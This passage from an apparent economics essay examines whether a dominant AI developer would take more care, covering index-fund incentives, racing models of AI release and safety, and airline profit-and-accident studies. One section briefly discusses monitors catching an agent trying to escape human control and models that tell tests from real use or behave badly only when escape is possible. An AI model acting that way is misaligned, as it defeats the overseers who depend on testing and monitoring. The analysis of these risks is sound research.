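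Cleaner companies might attract more investment, so Azar and colleagues also studied companies near the boundary between two stock indexes, the Russell 1000 of larger American companies and the Russell 2000 of smaller ones. Chance largely determines which index these companies join, but joining the Russell 2000 tends to raise the three managers' ownership because many of their funds track it. Emissions also fell after these increases in ownership.

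The effect was small. In the working-paper version, Ormazabal, Azar and colleagues (2020) found that a one-standard-deviation increase in the managers' ownership was associated with about 2% lower emissions. The managers may also have wanted to please clients who cared about the climate or to prepare companies for new regulation, and neither motive requires them to weigh one company's losses against another's.

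*The Limits of Portfolio Primacy* (Tallarita, 2023) estimates that such funds bear less than half as much of the cost of climate change as they would if their investments matched the world economy. This is because their investments are concentrated in rich countries, while climate change will do more damage in poor ones. India, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America have 52% of the world's people and 15% of its GDP but provide only 8% of the revenues behind BlackRock's 30 largest exchange-traded funds. The funds also own large companies, so they do not bear the losses of consumers, family businesses or small farmers.

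Discounting the future reduces their incentive further. Suppose a fund owns 1% of the economy and could prevent $1 trillion of damage in 2100. If it discounted at 7% a year, the return that investors in shares typically expect, it would pay at most $55 million in 2023. At 2%, the rate that many experts consider right for society, it would pay about $2 billion. Discounting matters less for AI if the danger is near. Over ten years, a 7% rate cuts the value of preventing harm by about half and a 2% rate by about a fifth.

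For extinction, the value of people's lives is the more serious omission. In Jones's main case, the lives at stake are worth about 120 years of GDP. If all of a country's companies were worth two years of GDP, an investor who owned them all would lose less than 2% of the value of those lives.

Even investors who want more safety may be unable to get it. Founders hold 60.8% of the votes at Meta and 52.9% at Alphabet because some of their shares carry ten votes each, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026) reports that Anthropic's founders kept 50.1% of the votes on general matters when the company went public in November 2026, though a trust set up to protect its mission can appoint most of the directors.

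Other shareholders have also shown little interest, so founders' control is not the only obstacle. Proposals about AI at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta won 21.4% of the vote on average in 2024 and 7.6% in 2026. One at Alphabet, which would have made a board committee officially responsible for overseeing AI, received 3.7%. Even if every founder voted against it, only about 8% of the remaining votes were in favour, though some shareholders may have thought the committee already had too much to do. The three big managers have also pulled back from climate proposals, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

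Managers also have conflicts of interest. A measure that slowed AI but made the economy safer could benefit a fund that owned the whole market and hurt one that owned only technology shares. The same manager may run both. Managers also face a free-rider problem, as developers do. They compete on low fees, and Tallarita (2021) notes that a manager who pays to influence companies shares the benefits with every competitor.

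Tallarita worries that trusting index funds to fix the climate could weaken public support for regulation. The Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine replied that BlackRock would probably do something even if governments did not. Fund managers seem less likely to act on AI now than when Levine wrote, given the votes at Alphabet and the managers' retreat from similar causes.

### When everyday safety also prevents catastrophes

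A developer's precautions against accidents that cost it money might also prevent catastrophes. Trout argues that nobody can sell insurance against human extinction, but that reducing smaller catastrophes should also reduce the risk of extinction to the extent that the two are correlated. Suppose a monitor costs a developer $100 million and saves it $150 million by stopping agents from deleting customers' files. If the monitor would also catch an agent trying to escape human control, everyone else gets that protection without paying for it.

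Probably the best argument that a dominant developer's incentives help outsiders is that a developer with more customers gains more from reliable agents, so it should invest more in precautions that also protect everyone else, though how much they do so depends on the risk.

The overlap is most plausible for agents that ignore instructions. Customers dislike such agents, the failures happen often enough to study, and a model that gets around a small restriction may do so for the same reason another would get around a large one. But Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, which means dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. A model might also behave well in ordinary work and badly only when it had a real chance of escaping human control, and fixing everyday failures would not necessarily prevent that.

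Safeguards against small and catastrophic cyberattacks also overlap somewhat. A filter that blocks requests to break into a small company's network may also block a request to attack a hospital system, and frequent small attempts give the developer plenty of data for improving it. However, the most dangerous attackers are likely to be more skilled and will keep adapting until something works. Insurers are unlikely to add much of the missing pressure on the developer to prevent these attacks, because they will always struggle to control or price criminal misuse, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026).

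Biological weapons attacks have hardly any everyday equivalent, so developers don't get regular customer complaints that would also teach them how to prevent an engineered pandemic. LawAI notes that liability works poorly for uninsurable risks that are unlikely to produce smaller incidents as warnings. Training a model to resist users who try to talk it out of its rules should help against both ordinary misuse and bioweapons, but testing whether the model can guide a novice through making a virus has little value to paying customers.

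Several companies nevertheless added safeguards to models they released in 2025, after they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Fear of regulation, concern for reputation and their leaders' own beliefs could all explain that decision better than customer demand.

Better everyday safety can also increase the larger risk by making people trust AI with more. If a monitor halves the chance of a serious failure in each task but customers then give agents three times as many tasks, the expected number of serious failures rises by half. The developer earns money from the extra tasks, so it has an incentive to encourage them.

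## Models of one developer and of several in a race

A developer may release a dangerous model because it fears that a rival will release one first, or because other people will bear most of the harm. Merging the rivals would remove the first reason but not the second. Several economic models from 2026 help separate these reasons.

### One developer deciding when to release

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) starts with a developer that has no rivals. Its new model is unsafe with probability *λ*. Releasing a safe model earns the firm 1, the unit for all the other amounts, and gives consumers a benefit worth *C*. Releasing an unsafe one causes a catastrophe that costs society *D*, of which the firm pays *L* in liability.

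With only one chance to release, the firm goes ahead if its expected profit is larger than its expected liability:

(1 − *λ*) × 1 > *λ* × *L*, which means *λ* < 1 ÷ (1 + *L*).

Society also counts the consumers' benefit and the whole of the harm, so release is worthwhile if

(1 − *λ*) × (1 + *C*) > *λ* × *D*, which means *λ* < (1 + *C*) ÷ (1 + *C* + *D*).

The two limits are the same only if

*L* = *D* ÷ (1 + *C*).

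Suppose *C* is 4 and *D* is 500. The firm receives a fifth of the benefit of a safe model, so it should pay 100, a fifth of the harm from an unsafe one. Both limits are then about 1%. If the firm has to pay only 20, it will release the model at any risk below about 4.8%. If it has to pay the full 500, it will refuse any risk above 0.2% and hold back some models that are worth releasing.

The formula also shows that capturing more of the benefit can make a developer less careful. Suppose a dominant firm raises its prices and takes half of the consumers' gain, so that it earns 3 and they keep 2. Society's limit is still 1%. But if its liability stays at 20, the firm will now accept a risk of up to 13%, because it gains more from a release.

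The full model has two periods. The firm can release its AI model immediately or spend the first period testing it. The test never flags a safe model as unsafe, but it catches only some unsafe ones. An early release also reveals whether the AI model is safe, and the firm can withdraw it after a catastrophe. The table uses the same figures, with a liability of 20, a test that catches 90% of unsafe models, and equal weight on both periods.

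| Risk before testing | What the firm does | What is best for society |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.1% | Releases immediately | Release immediately |
| 1.1% to 5.3% | Releases immediately | Test first |
| 5.3% to 9.1% | Tests first | Test first |
| 9.1% to 33% | Tests first | Never release |
| Above 33% | Never releases | Never release |

Even without pressure from rivals, the firm skips tests that it should run and trusts a passing result too much. If the risk is 20% before testing, it is still about 2.4% after the model passes, which is low enough for the firm but too high for society.

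A liability of 100 would correct both mistakes, but that is a hundred times what a safe release earns in one period and may be more than the company can pay. The model also assumes that society survives the first catastrophe and learns from it, so it fits a large cyberattack better than human extinction.

### The temptation to go first

Choi and colleagues then add a second, identical firm. If both firms release at the same time, they split the market and the liability equally. If only one releases early and its model turns out to be safe, it keeps more than half of the market after the other releases. This first-mover advantage could arise because early users provide data for improving the model, because a developer with better models can use them to speed up its own research, or because customers find it hard to switch.

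Suppose the risk is 6%, a firm with the whole market would face a liability of 20, and testing is perfect. The two firms' models are so similar that either both are safe or neither is. Releasing in the first period would lose 0.26 on average (0.94 in expected profit minus 1.2 in expected liability), so an owner of both firms would wait and test. The table gives each firm's expected profit over both periods.

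| Market share the first firm keeps | Both wait | Both release early | Only one releases early (early firm / late firm) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.30 / 0.38 | Both wait |
| 70% | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.40 / 0.28 | Depends on what each expects |
| 80% | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.49 / 0.19 | Both release early |

When the first firm keeps 80%, each firm does better by releasing early whatever the other does, yet both end up with less than if both had waited. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. When the first firm keeps 70%, each firm would wait if it trusted the other to wait. But a firm that expects the other to release early does so too, partly because the two would then share the early loss. Choi and colleagues call this fear of missing out and find that it greatly widens the range of cases in which firms race.

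Similar technology makes the race more likely. A head start is worth most when the other firm's model is also safe, because otherwise there is no competitor to get ahead of, and similar models are more likely to both be safe. Similarity makes little difference when each model has a 6% risk of being unsafe, because the chance that both are safe is 94% if they are identical and 88% if their risks are independent. At a 55% risk, the chances are 45% and 20%.

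### Waiting for a rival to experiment

Rivals can also delay release for longer than is good for their own profits. If their models are nearly identical, each firm may wait for the other to release first so that it can learn from the result.

Suppose the models are identical, the risk is 7.5%, the test catches only three quarters of unsafe models, and the first firm keeps 60% of the market. A firm that went first would expect to lose 0.02, while the other would gain 0.37 by watching. So neither goes first, and each earns 0.13 by relying on its own test. Their combined profit is 0.27, compared with 0.35 if one had gone first.

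Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry, but it is insufficient only for the firms, which lose money by waiting. With the earlier values of 4 for *C* and 500 for *D*, an early release would bring society expected benefits of about 9 and expected harm of nearly 38, so waiting protects everyone else.

The firms in the model keep their test results to themselves. In this example they would do much better by sharing them, since a fault found in one model would also be in the other:

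| | Firms' combined profit | Net effect on society |
|---|---|---|
| One firm releases early | 0.35 | −28 |
| Both test in private | 0.27 | −12 |
| Both test and share the results | 0.83 | +2 |

If the two firms merged, their owner would automatically have all the test results. But the firms could get the same advantage by agreeing to share results, provided each trusted the other to report bad ones.

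Choi and colleagues set liability equal to the profit from a safe release and vary the risk. The race to the bottom occurs at the lower risks they consider, insufficient entry occurs at higher ones, and neither occurs above about 73%. All these risks are above 50%, because with so little liability the firms would release immediately at any lower risk. The order of the results is therefore more useful than the percentages.

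### Speed against safety

In Choi and colleagues' model, firms choose when to release their AI but not how safe to make it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) had earlier modelled the choice of safety. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a given capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins.

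If there is no disaster, the winner receives a payoff of 1 and each of the other teams receives 1 minus its "enmity", which measures how much it minds losing. If there is a disaster, every team receives 0. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on this model, points out that enmity may be low if coming first brings little advantage or if a disaster would damage an economy that all the firms depend on.

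If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader can afford a safety level of

its lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. With an enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose 0.6. If the leader chose a higher safety level, the second team would gain by cutting its own safety and overtaking. A developer that is far ahead can therefore be much safer than one in a close race with the same number of competitors.

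*Racing to the precipice* found that more teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill in winning the race. More surprisingly, the danger can also rise when teams know more about one another. But a team with no rivals would choose perfect safety, because safety only slows it down and it would lose everything in a disaster. The model therefore cannot show whether a monopolist would neglect other people's losses.

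The race is also less severe if a small lead does not guarantee victory. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* examines the unrealistic assumptions behind simple racing models and derives a condition for when cutting safety pays. For small changes between evenly matched teams, it pays only if

percentage rise in the chance of winning × share of value lost if the rival wins > percentage fall in safety.

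Suppose a team could raise its chance of winning from 50% to 60% by cutting safety from 90% to 81%. Its chance of winning would rise by 20% in relative terms, and safety would fall by 10%. The trade is worthwhile if a rival's victory would destroy 80% of the value, since 20% × 80% is 16%, which is more than 10%. It is not worthwhile if a rival's victory would destroy only 30%, since 20% × 30% is 6%.

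### Why more firms can mean more risk

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) adds market structure to this kind of race. In its model, firms compete to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the chance of what the paper calls doom.

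When more firms share the same total resources, each devotes a larger fraction of its share to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though the arrival of AGI would on average leave them worse off. Dziuda says this is "because other firms are racing," as quoted by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work. A firm that drops out still suffers if another firm causes a catastrophe, so it may as well try to win.

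An invented example shows how there can be a critical number of firms. Suppose the winner gains $100 billion if AGI is safe, but there is a 40% chance that it is unsafe and every firm loses $50 billion, whoever built it. With *n* equal firms, each expects to gain 60/*n* − 20 billion dollars. Two firms would each expect to gain $10 billion, three would break even, and five would each expect to lose $8 billion. But if one of the five withdrew and the risk stayed the same, it would expect to lose $20 billion, so it stays in. This example holds the risk fixed, whereas in the economists' model more firms also make catastrophe more likely.

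A race with fewer firms than the critical number can still be unacceptable to people outside those firms. In the example, the two firms expect a profit from a gamble with a 40% chance of catastrophe.

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also reduces the chance of doom if there are fewer firms than the critical number, but increases it if there are more. The likely reason is impatience. Firms that expect to profit from AGI are in a hurry, and extra resources let them spend more on safety without waiting much longer. Firms that expect to lose from AGI have a reason to delay it, but that reason weakens if well-funded rivals will build it soon anyway. A limit on computing power might therefore make a crowded race safer but a race between two firms more dangerous.

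Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that several policies can help in some circumstances, including mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public developer. They expect that if one firm can convincingly commit to slowing down, its competitors will slow down too. Such firms would also have a selfish reason to support common rules.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* gives less reason for optimism about a commitment by one firm. In its model, a little restraint by one firm leads rivals to slow down only if the prize for winning is large enough compared with what each firm keeps whether or not it wins. With two firms, any prize is large enough. With three, the prize must be more than three times what each firm keeps, and with four, more than eight times. A restrained leader would therefore find it easier to slow one competitor than several.

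The same model gives a rough idea of how much the number of firms might matter. Each firm chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. The dangerous period begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

| Who sets the pace | Length of the dangerous period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
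| Four or five laboratories racing | 15 months | 81% |
| Three laboratories racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Two laboratories racing | 28 months | 53% |
| Three laboratories under a common rule that maximizes their joint payoff | 69 months | 6% |

These results come from an illustrative scenario whose assumptions include the 75% risk. They suggest that removing one of three competitors helps much less than an agreement that binds all three. A single owner of the whole industry would presumably choose something close to the common rule, but would still accept a 6% chance of catastrophe because the joint payoff leaves out everyone else's losses.

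*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) compares two rival firms with a monopolist more directly. In its model, advancing the technology risks a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits, and each firm decides when to stop. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the more advanced firm goes at least as far as a monopolist would. This result depends on the assumption that a rival's progress never weakens a firm's reason to continue.

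The rivals also eventually reach a point where each would stop if the other did, and because each can see the other stop, both do. In several versions of the model, this point is close to where a monopolist would stop, so a merger would improve little. But if firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, both may race until there is a disaster. Information about rivals can therefore help in this model, because seeing a rival stop makes it safer for a firm to stop too. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, such information increases the danger, because knowing that a competitor is close behind encourages a firm to hurry.

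### Whether rivalry or harm to outsiders is the root problem

In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2020) argues that developers who believe they are in a winner-take-all race have a strong incentive to cut corners. In an online exchange about the essay, a reader objected that competition often makes products safer, as when carmakers and sellers of baby products advertise safety because customers will pay for it. The reader thought the real cause of danger was the externality, and that safety would not be a big problem if AGI threatened only its developers and their customers.

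Dafoe replied that he meant the safety of the developer and the world, not the safety that a customer buys. He was worried about safety that does not help a firm win, since competition will encourage any that does. He also argued that a race can be dangerous even if the competitors are the only people at risk. Each one's effort to win lowers the others' chances, so together they put too much effort into winning. The pressure is greatest when the race is close, and slight when one competitor is so far ahead that extra effort makes no difference. Dafoe agreed that harm to outsiders can make a race much worse.

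Another reader mentioned how long carmakers took to make seat belts standard. The first reader answered that only 2% of Ford's customers had paid $27 for them when they were optional. That figure supports the view that competition gives customers the safety they want, but what customers want for themselves is a poor guide to what outsiders need.

In these models, either cause is enough by itself to make developers take too much risk. Armstrong and colleagues' teams race towards disaster although their model contains no outsiders, and Choi and colleagues' lone developer releases too early although it has no rivals. The case for a dominant developer therefore depends on how much each cause contributes. The table gives the highest risk at which firms in Choi and colleagues' model release immediately. It uses the earlier values of *C* and *D* and assumes perfect testing, identical models and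 a first firm that keeps 80% of the market. The highest risk at which immediate release is best for society is 1.0%.

| | Liability of 20 | Liability of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| One developer | 4.8% | 1.0% |
| Two developers | 6.1% | 1.3% |
| Two developers, each expecting the other to release | 7.4% | 1.6% |

Merging the two firms without changing their liability lowers the limit from 6.1% to 4.8%, while correcting their liability without merging them lowers it to 1.3%. Harm to outsiders is therefore the larger problem in this example, because a liability of 20 is so far below the correct level. If liability were already 95, the merger would do more good than correcting the remaining shortfall.

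*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* instead gives rivalry the larger role in its main scenario. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12% if winning the prize no longer depended on speed, but only to 33% if each laboratory instead counted all the danger that its research creates for the others. The contest for the prize explains 65% of the gap between racing and the common rule, averaged over the two orders in which the causes could be removed. It explains 44% in a scenario where the risk at full speed is 25%.

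This is consistent with the table because the externality here includes only the harm that laboratories do to one another and excludes the harm to the public that Dafoe's critic had in mind. The contest's role is also large partly because the paper sets the contest's strength at whatever level makes the laboratories race at the assumed speed.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that a shared catastrophe may not deter a race, however bad it is. Because every competitor bears the risk, it cancels out when each one compares moving now with moving later. Developers may therefore race even if they fear for their own lives and judge the risk correctly. The laboratory that Jones describes reasons in much the same way, and keeps racing because it expects the danger to arrive anyway. A developer with no serious rivals could not reason this way, which is one of the better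 arguments for dominance.

### What the case for fewer firms assumes

The case for fewer firms is strongest if speed and safety compete for the same money, computing power and time. It is weaker for safety work that also makes a product more useful, since that work can help a firm win the race.

What happens to the resources of merging firms also matters. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues hold the industry's total resources fixed when they compare a few firms with many. A dominant developer might instead use its profits to build more powerful models faster, which was one of Vipra and Korinek's doubts. The model's results suggest that such a developer might still be safer if it had few competitors, but outsiders would have less time to prepare.

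The pressure to race also depends on how much a firm gains by coming first. If customers could easily switch to a later and better model, releasing early would bring little lasting advantage. Choi and colleagues suggest supporting openly available models, which should weaken the first-mover advantage, and giving academic researchers access to computing power and data, which should encourage more varied technology. Both measures would reduce the pressure to race without reducing the number of firms.

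Similarly, Choi and colleagues assume that harm is proportional to market share, so two firms that split the market evenly do the same total expected harm as one firm with all of it. This may understate the harm from a monopolist. They note that a flaw in a widely used model could disrupt banks, hospitals and government agencies at the same time. If such a failure did more than twice the harm of one affecting half as many customers, two different models would be safer than one.

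A merger helps outsiders only to the extent that the merged firm's own losses reflect theirs. If a catastrophe in the first example did 5,000 in harm instead of 500, society's limit would fall from 1% to 0.1%. The lone developer, whose own loss would still be 20, would still release models with a risk of up to 4.8%.

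## Profit and accident rates in airlines

A developer that merged with its rivals would probably become more profitable as well as less hurried. If more profitable companies take more care, that is another reason to expect safer products from a dominant developer. Airlines are a good test of this idea because large American carriers must disclose their accounts and the government records their accidents. Most studies find a modest link between profit and safety, which is clearest among smaller airlines and hard to detect among the largest.

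### Why profit might affect safety

An airline that is short of cash may put off maintenance or training that it knows is worth the money. Even a profitable airline may be short of cash if it has just bought a new fleet, while a loss-making company with willing investors may have plenty to spend on safety.

An airline close to bankruptcy also has less to lose from a crash, because its owners can lose no more than the little the company is still worth. Like Shavell's judgment-proof firms, it may therefore gamble on cutting inspections. Savage also describes a less callous case, in which managers cut costs to keep a struggling airline operating until business improves.

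Klein and Leffler's argument that profit works as a bond also implies that profitable airlines have more reason to be careful, because they lose more if passengers catch them being careless. But an airline saves money immediately by being careless, and the crashes may come much later. Savage notes that even a very careless airline might fly for several years before its crash record looked any worse.

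Managers can also reduce safety without meaning to. Airlines have several layers of protection against accidents, and nobody can say exactly how much removing one raises the risk. A head of maintenance may therefore find it hard to resist demands to cut costs.

Low profits and accidents could go together for other reasons, though. Accidents cost money, so they might cause the low profits. Good managers might also be better at both making money and avoiding accidents. Higher profits could even go with more accidents, since an airline that skimps on maintenance will look more profitable until something fails.

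### Rose's study of 35 carriers

*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) followed 35 large American passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. Rose counted events that killed or seriously injured someone or substantially damaged an aircraft. The airlines averaged 1.3 such accidents a year, and about one in eight was fatal. She measured profit by operating margin, the percentage of revenue left after operating costs but before interest and tax. She used the previous year's margin because an accident this year cannot have reduced last year's profit.

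When accidents are this rare, the number in any one year is largely luck. Rose therefore used a Poisson model, a standard way to describe counts of rare events. It gives each flight a small chance of an accident:

expected accidents = flights × exp(*a* + *b* × last year's margin + other factors),

where exp means the number 2.718 raised to the power in brackets. The other factors were the year, the average length of the airline's flights, its accumulated experience, its share of international flights and whether it was an Alaskan carrier.

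Rose estimated *b* at −0.97, so a margin one standard deviation (7.6 percentage points) higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents the following year. For an airline with the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that is a drop from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million flights.

This effect is small compared with others in the same data. Accident rates fell by about 7% a year over the period, so the effect of the extra profit was roughly equal to one year of the industry's general progress. Alaskan carriers had about three and a half times as many accidents per flight as comparable airlines elsewhere. The estimate is also imprecise, and the data are consistent with anything from a 14% drop in accidents to a slight increase.

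Rose found a larger and more precise effect when she compared each airline with its own long-run average instead of with other airlines. Lasting differences in management quality cannot explain that result, so she took it as support for a causal link. But an airline can still hire worse managers, and an accident two years ago may have hurt last year's profit. Savage calls this an element of "chicken and egg" in all such studies.

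Rose then divided the airlines by size. Small ones made fewer than 75,000 flights a year, and the six large ones, including American, Delta and United, made more than 225,000. She also examined incidents, which are hazardous events that don't cause death, serious injury or substantial damage, at 26 airlines from 1981 to 1986. The table, calculated from her estimates, shows the change in accident and incident rates associated with a profit margin five percentage points above an airline's own average.

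| Size of airline | Accidents | Reported incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Small | −13% | −19% |
| Medium | −9% | −13% |
| Large | −3% (not significant) | +4% |

Rose also compared the large airlines with one another and estimated that profit had almost exactly zero effect on their accidents. The accident figures alone were not enough to prove that large airlines differed from small ones in this respect, but the difference was clear in the incident figures.

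Large airlines reported more incidents when they were more profitable, perhaps because of how incidents are reported. Officials cannot easily tell when an airline has kept quiet about a near miss, and Rose notes that a careful airline may report more of its incidents than a careless one. If airlines report a larger share of their incidents when they are doing well, reported incidents could rise with profit even though flying had not become more dangerous. The same bias would make a link between profit and safety harder to find at smaller airlines, which makes the result for them more convincing.

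Rose offers several explanations for the difference between large and small airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) may monitor large carriers more closely, partly because an airline with many flights has a more informative safety record. Large airlines may also find it easier to borrow, or have more money of their own. Outsiders may know more about how safe large airlines are, which would make it harder for those airlines to skimp on safety unnoticed.

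Rose could not tell from her data which explanation was right, or whether the link came from cash, the risk of bankruptcy or reputation. She had no reliable figures for what airlines spent on safety. Small airlines reported more incidents when they had more working capital (short-term assets minus short-term debts), which counts against a simple shortage of cash as the cause, but Rose found this result difficult to interpret. Her "small" airlines were also fairly big by industry standards, because the data left out commuter airlines and most regional ones.

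### Studies that found something different

According to Rose's 1991 review, Golbe (1986) looked at 11 major domestic airlines in the 1960s and found that the more profitable ones had slightly more accidents, but the difference was not statistically significant. The review points out that Golbe had few accidents to work with and studied only the biggest carriers, where Rose had also found no clear link between profit and accidents.

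An airline with 300,000 flights a year and an average safety record would have about one accident a year. It would have to fly for more than 1,000 years at each rate to distinguish 3.42 accidents per million flights from 3.17. A study of 11 airlines over a few years therefore had almost no chance of finding an effect as small as the one Rose reported.

Dionne, Gagné and colleagues (1997) examined 120 Canadian airlines from 1976 to 1987 in *Debt, moral hazard and airline safety*. Like Rose, they found no significant link between operating margin and accidents at large airlines. But smaller airlines with higher margins had more accidents. Smaller airlines that spent more on maintenance had fewer accidents, which suggests that some of the high margins may have come from spending less on maintenance.

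Debt can make an airline safer by paying for useful investment, or less safe by leaving owners with less of their own money at stake. Dionne and colleagues found that the first effect was stronger at financially healthy airlines and the second at airlines in trouble. Among smaller airlines whose assets exceeded their debts, those with more debt relative to equity were safer. Airlines with negative equity were less safe. This supports the theory about gambling near bankruptcy more than a general rule that profit makes airlines careful.

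A measure of solvency might then predict accidents better than profit does. Noronha and Singal (2004), in *Financial health and airline safety*, used bond ratings, which are judgements of how likely a company is to repay its debts. Airlines rated one full letter higher had a 10% lower probability of a mishap. Rating agencies also consider a company's size and market position, so the result may not be due to financial health alone.

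Peter Madsen's study found that an airline's accident risk was highest when it was very close to its profit target, which challenges the idea that the weakest airlines are the most dangerous. According to Brigham Young University, where Madsen was an assistant professor, the study covered 133 American airlines and their 915 accidents from 1990 to 2007. Each 10% deviation from the target, in either direction, was associated with a 7% lower likelihood of an accident. The pattern also held for 5,829 less serious incidents.

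Madsen attributes this to people taking more risks when a goal is within reach, often without realizing it. An airline far above its target doesn't need to take risks, and one far below can't reach the target by trimming its maintenance budget slightly.

This pattern could explain why earlier studies disagreed. Suppose the accident risk is 100 for an airline that exactly meets its profit target, 93 for one that is 10% above or below it, and 86 for one that is 20% above or below it. Higher profits would then go with fewer accidents in a sample of airlines that mostly beat their targets, but with more accidents in a sample that mostly missed them.

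Madsen's result doesn't necessarily contradict the theory about bankruptcy, because "far below target" in his study meant much worse than the airline's own recent results. An airline whose margin drops from 15% to 5% is well below target but in no danger of failing, while an airline that loses money every year could be on target.

Later work has mostly supported Rose. *Revisiting the relationship between profitability and air carrier safety* (Raghavan and Rhoades, 2005) used American data from 1980 to 2002. According to Savage, it found a weak link between profitability and safety at 18 regional airlines and no significant link at 12 major ones. *Reducing airline accident risk and saving lives* (Khadivar, Murphy and Walker, 2024) found fewer accidents at profitable airlines in a sample of 372 carriers from 70 countries. Airlines with qualified directors and stable leadership also had fewer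 accidents, so management may matter as well as profit.

Fuel prices can help show whether low profits lead to accidents, rather than the reverse, because a crash cannot change the price of fuel. Fuel makes up 20% to 30% of airlines' operating costs, and airlines cannot easily pass an increase on to passengers. *Economic Pressures on Airlines' Safety Performance* (Stamolampros, 2022) compared monthly fuel prices with 1,628 American accidents and serious incidents between 1990 and 2014. A 10% rise in the fuel price was associated with 8% to 9% more accidents and serious incidents three months later. It was also associated with more violations of workplace safety rules per inspection, which suggests that managers were cutting corners.

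That is some of the best evidence that financial pressure itself reduces safety, but the effect appeared only after a delay of three months. After one month the estimate had the opposite sign, and after two it was close to zero. Because the effect depends so much on the choice of delay, it may be partly a coincidence.

### Profit, size and market share

A dominant AI developer would probably be profitable and large and have a high market share. Evidence about one of these traits may not apply to the others, because an airline can have one without the others. A small Alaskan airline might be the only one serving some towns and still lose money. United was one of the largest airlines in the country, yet it competed with American on many of its routes.

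Most of the research is about profit, and it suggests that more profitable airlines are often somewhat safer. It doesn't show that profits from market power make airlines safer. Until 1978 the US government controlled airlines' fares and routes, so for most of the years Rose studied, profits depended on officials' decisions as well as on competition.

In Rose's study, size mattered mainly because large airlines' safety varied less with their finances. Their accident rates were not clearly lower than those of small airlines after she controlled for other differences. If AI developers behaved similarly, a large developer would be less likely to cut safety work in a bad year, but it might not do more of it in a good one.

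Rose did not measure market share. Stamolampros measured concentration and found fewer accidents when concentration increased. The result was too weak to be conclusive in the main analysis, but it was stronger in several alternative versions. The analysis relates accidents to the change in concentration during the same month, which is too soon for higher profits to have paid for better maintenance or training.

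National market concentration also varied little, from about 0.08 to 0.14 on the scale used earlier for airports, where a single airline scores 1. That is equivalent to a market of 7 to 13 equally sized airlines, so the data contain nothing close to a dominant firm.

Sleiman (2021), in *Aviation Economics*, reports that passengers suffered fewer injuries when the American market was less competitive. The analysis covers 1995 to 2018 and counts injuries only in flights that had an accident, so it cannot show whether accidents became less common. Sleiman suggests that airlines put some of their extra profits into safety but does not measure safety spending. Rose's results make this explanation doubtful, because profit seemed to affect safety least at the largest airlines.

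Deregulation in 1978 was a better test of how competition affects safety. If competition made airlines spend too little on safety, accident rates should have risen or at least fallen more slowly. Rose's review reports that the accident rate of established airlines was 54% lower in 1979–85 than in 1970–78. The rate of accidents that began with equipment failure fell by 71%, even though cuts to maintenance should have raised that rate the most. Accident rates had already been falling for decades, and they stayed close to the earlier trend.

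Mergers are the most direct parallel to a dominant AI developer, but research on them has concentrated on fares and service rather than safety. GAO's *Airline Competition* (2026), a report by the auditors of the United States Congress, reviews studies of American airline mergers. In the short run, fares rose and service, such as punctuality, got worse on routes that lost a competitor. Worse service does not necessarily mean worse safety. Savage cites research that found no link between service complaints and safety problems at nine major airlines, but did find one at 21 regional airlines.

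### What regulation contributes

An airline's finances can affect its safety if it would choose to be safer than the law requires. If the law requires more than the airline would choose, profit should matter only as far as the airline can get away with breaking the rules. Rose points out that this depends on the cost of complying, the chance of being caught and the size of the penalty. If regulators inspect the largest airlines more closely, that could explain why profit made so little difference to their safety.

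Commuter airlines are an example of how much regulation can improve safety. In 1978 the FAA required them to have better-qualified pilots, more crew training and more maintenance, and for the first time specified the minimum equipment for their flights. Passenger deaths per million boardings fell by more than half between 1970–78 and 1979–85. New aircraft account for some of the drop, because airlines were replacing piston-engine planes with more reliable turboprops.

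By comparison, Rose's overall estimate implies that raising an airline's profit margin by 20 percentage points would reduce accidents by only about 18%. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that profits would have to rise a lot to make airlines much safer.

A large company can sometimes hold its smaller partners to safety standards, as a regulator would. During the 1970s, commuter airlines in the network of Allegheny, a larger carrier that later became USAir, had as good a safety record as the jet airlines, while other commuter airlines had far more accidents. Allegheny may have insisted on higher standards because its own reputation was at risk. Rose's review presents this only as suggestive evidence that an airline's own investment matters.

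Regulation may also have made new airlines safer than one would expect from their inexperience. According to the review, Evans (1989) found that airlines that entered the market after 1978 had less than half the accident rate of established ones, and thought closer scrutiny might be the reason. However, a passenger's risk of death was much higher on one group of 19 new jet airlines, at about 1 in 870,000 flights, compared with 1 in 11.8 million on established carriers. That difference comes entirely from three crashes, each on a different new airline.

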